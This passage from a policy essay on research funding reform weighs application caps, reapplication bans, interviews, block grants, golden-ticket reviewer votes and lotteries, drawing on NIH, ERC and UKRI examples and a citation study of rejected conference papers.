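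A funder can reduce this harm by using applicants' records to check their claims rather than to rank them. If an applicant claims to have mastered a technique, AI could check whether their publications support this, and the funder could ask for an explanation if they don't. A newcomer with nothing to check would need another way to show competence. Limiting how much money one person can hold would also counter the concentration of funding. NIH has proposed a limit on how many project grants a researcher can hold at once (NIH, *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*, 2026).

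Interviews can test newcomers and established researchers in the same way, because applicants have to explain and defend their plans without help. In the earlier example where reviewers share half of their errors, the funded projects had an average merit of 0.99. Adding an interview as accurate as one independent review for every applicant would raise that average to 1.17. Nobody appears to have measured how accurate interviews are in this setting, and interviews may favour confident speakers and people fluent in the panel's language.

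Interviews are affordable for large grants. If a panel of five interviews three candidates per grant and spends an hour on each, the cost is £600 at £40 per person per hour. That is 0.12% of a £500,000 grant but 6% of a £10,000 one.

Block grants avoid project proposals. Research England gives universities money by formula, and the universities decide how to spend it, so researchers have less reason to send a funder large numbers of applications. The money can also support ideas at an early stage. Trattner and LaRosa call for support that reaches promising questions before researchers can write a strong proposal about them. But formulas tend to favour universities that are already strong, and the university still has to choose between its researchers, often with less outside scrutiny. Salmon and Coe (2026) report in *A suite of changes to Research England funding, unpacked* that Research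 England is changing some of its funding from 2027-28 and reviewing its institutional research funding.

### Limits on applications

The NIH introduced its cap of six applications per researcher per year in September 2025. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) states that only 1.3% of applicants in 2024 had submitted more than six. Even if each of them had submitted ten, the cap would have removed about five applications for every hundred applicants. The cap protects against someone who has AI agents submit dozens of proposals, but not against growth in the number of applicants.

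A year later, the NIH was reviewing more than 35,000 applications for a single round, with small-business applications still to come, according to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). The previous record was 33,640. To cope, most panels now discuss only 30% to 35% of applications, instead of about half. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without discussion.

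A tighter cap on proposals per person can improve the choice of projects as well as reduce the work, because applicants know things about their ideas that reviewers can't see. A researcher with three ideas who can submit only one will usually pick the one they believe in most, although some will pick the one most likely to be funded. If they judged perfectly, the idea they believed in most would on average be 0.85 standard deviations better than their typical idea. According to the University of South Bohemia, the ERC's 2027 work programme allows one proposal per person.

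UKRI more often limits institutions than individuals. Salmon describes a recent call for turning research into products in which UKRI set each institution's limit by its number of research staff. Salmon also cites a review of funders' practices that identified two hazards: universities have to run their own selection, and some have little experience of doing so.

The effect on quality depends on how well universities choose. In the earlier screening example, rejecting half the applicants at random did clear harm, while a screen as accurate as the small AI model in UKRI's test did almost none. A university committee could easily be that accurate, but it might also favour senior colleagues, and the funder would never see the projects the committee rejected.

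Some funders restrict reapplication instead. In April 2026 the ERC announced that it would extend each of its existing bans on unsuccessful applicants by a year, because advising people to wait until their ideas were mature had had little effect, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). The longer bans would have applied to people who had already been rejected and could not have known about the new rule when they applied. Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and that many preferred a shorter first-stage proposal. The ERC withdrew the change for most grants within two weeks. Wider restrictions remain for Synergy Grants, and the 2028 rules are still undecided (ERC, 2026).

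The UK's Natural Environment Research Council went further in 2025 and stopped accepting rejected proposals unless it had invited the applicant to resubmit. UKRI argued that repeated resubmission has little chance of success and adds to assessors' work. James Wilsdon replied in Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned* (2025) that the policy could waste good ideas and end careers early. A RoRI study had found that near-misses which eventually won funding often did better than projects that narrowly won the first time. Persistent applicants may differ from those who gave up, so this comparison probably makes the near-misses look better than they are.

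The model of review scores also supports Wilsdon's conclusion. In the base example, with three reviews and 10% of proposals funded, more than half of the proposals that truly belong in the top 10% are rejected. A strict ban would make those mistakes permanent. The ERC's rule does less harm because it bars only applicants with low first-stage scores, whom reviewers can identify more reliably. AI also makes these bans harder to enforce because it can quickly rewrite an old project to look new, which wouldn't help an applicant get around a cap on applications per person.

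### Backing one enthusiastic reviewer

Averaging scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. A proposal with scores of 8, 4 and 4 loses to one with 6, 6 and 5, even if the reviewer who gave the 8 has seen something that the others missed. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer one such vote per round since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Reviewers would have many proposals to choose from. In one Swiss call, 22% of unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

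Wang tested the idea on the rejected conference papers described earlier. For each year, Wang used several rules to choose extra papers equal to 10% of the number accepted, then compared their later citations with those of a random draw. One rule imitated a golden ticket by ranking papers on the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers.

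| Rule for choosing the extra papers | Citation percentile points above a random draw | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement between reviewers | 1.91 | -0.26 to 4.29 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | -1.12 | -3.58 to 1.02 |

Funding the runners-up by average score beat the imitation golden ticket by 7.75 points. The rule based on the highest single score did well only because papers with one high score tend to have high averages, and its advantage also disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average. In 698 pairs of papers with the same average, having one reviewer who thought the paper good enough to accept made almost no difference to citations.

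The model of review scores predicts this. If reviewers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average contains all the information about merit in the scores, and one high score among low ones is mostly error. A golden ticket can help only if the enthusiastic reviewer knows something that the scores don't show. A specialist might, and a reviewer with only one ticket would presumably save it for a proposal they strongly believed in. Wang could not test this, because the reviewers had no tickets. The study also measured average citations, while supporters of golden tickets hope for rare breakthroughs. Until a funder publishes results, money for extra projects is probably better spent on the runners-up.

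### UKRI's mix, and what combines well with a lottery

UKRI is bringing together eight measures from October 2026.

| Measure | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Limits on applications to calls likely to attract many | Number of proposals |
| Larger and longer grants for government priorities | Number of competitions |
| More freedom for programme directors to choose how to assess | Fit between method and call |
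| In-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards | Information about the applicant |
| More distributed peer review for calls with many applications | Number of reviewers |
| Trial of early rejection by UKRI staff | Number of proposals that reviewers read |
| Trial of weighting several criteria | How scores count |
| Trial of AI on past applications | Possible later use of AI in assessment |

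Most of these measures manage the workload. Only the in-person checks are aimed directly at finding out what the written application cannot show, and UKRI plans them only for higher-risk awards. At an event reported by Salmon, Hetan Shah of the British Academy said that bigger grants are not always better in the humanities and social sciences. In *Understanding Changes to the UKRI Funding Strategy*, Couch (2026) asks which researchers, especially those early in their careers, will lose out from fewer grants, early rejection and interviews.

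The AI trial will compare the decisions a model would have made with UKRI's own. UKRI will need a sensible benchmark, because human panels would not reproduce their own decisions either. In the base example, an AI that picked only a third of the original winners would match the decisions as well as another panel could, though it might make different mistakes.

The eight measures do not include a lottery. The UK Metascience Unit ran simulations and trials of lotteries near the funding line and concluded in 2025 that the evidence was too weak to call them a highly effective tool. This fits the earlier calculation that a narrow draw changes little. With their new freedom, programme directors may still have more room to choose among middle-tier proposals at random.

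A lottery pairs most naturally with a limit on applications per person, because otherwise people can improve their odds by submitting many versions of one project. Distributed peer review also fits well. Applicants must review other proposals, so each extra entry means more work, and nine or ten reviews per proposal give the funder a better idea of which proposals are too close to separate. If the draw comes after review, the funder could interview only the winners and replace anyone who cannot explain their project, so it would need little more than one interview per grant.

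Ranking applicants by track record fits badly with a lottery, because it favours established researchers before the draw can give newcomers an equal chance. The Volkswagen Foundation's earlier lottery scheme instead hid applicants' names from the jury, according to *To fund or not to fund?*. Bans on reapplying need an exception for people who passed the review and lost the draw, since their rejection is not evidence about the quality of their projects.
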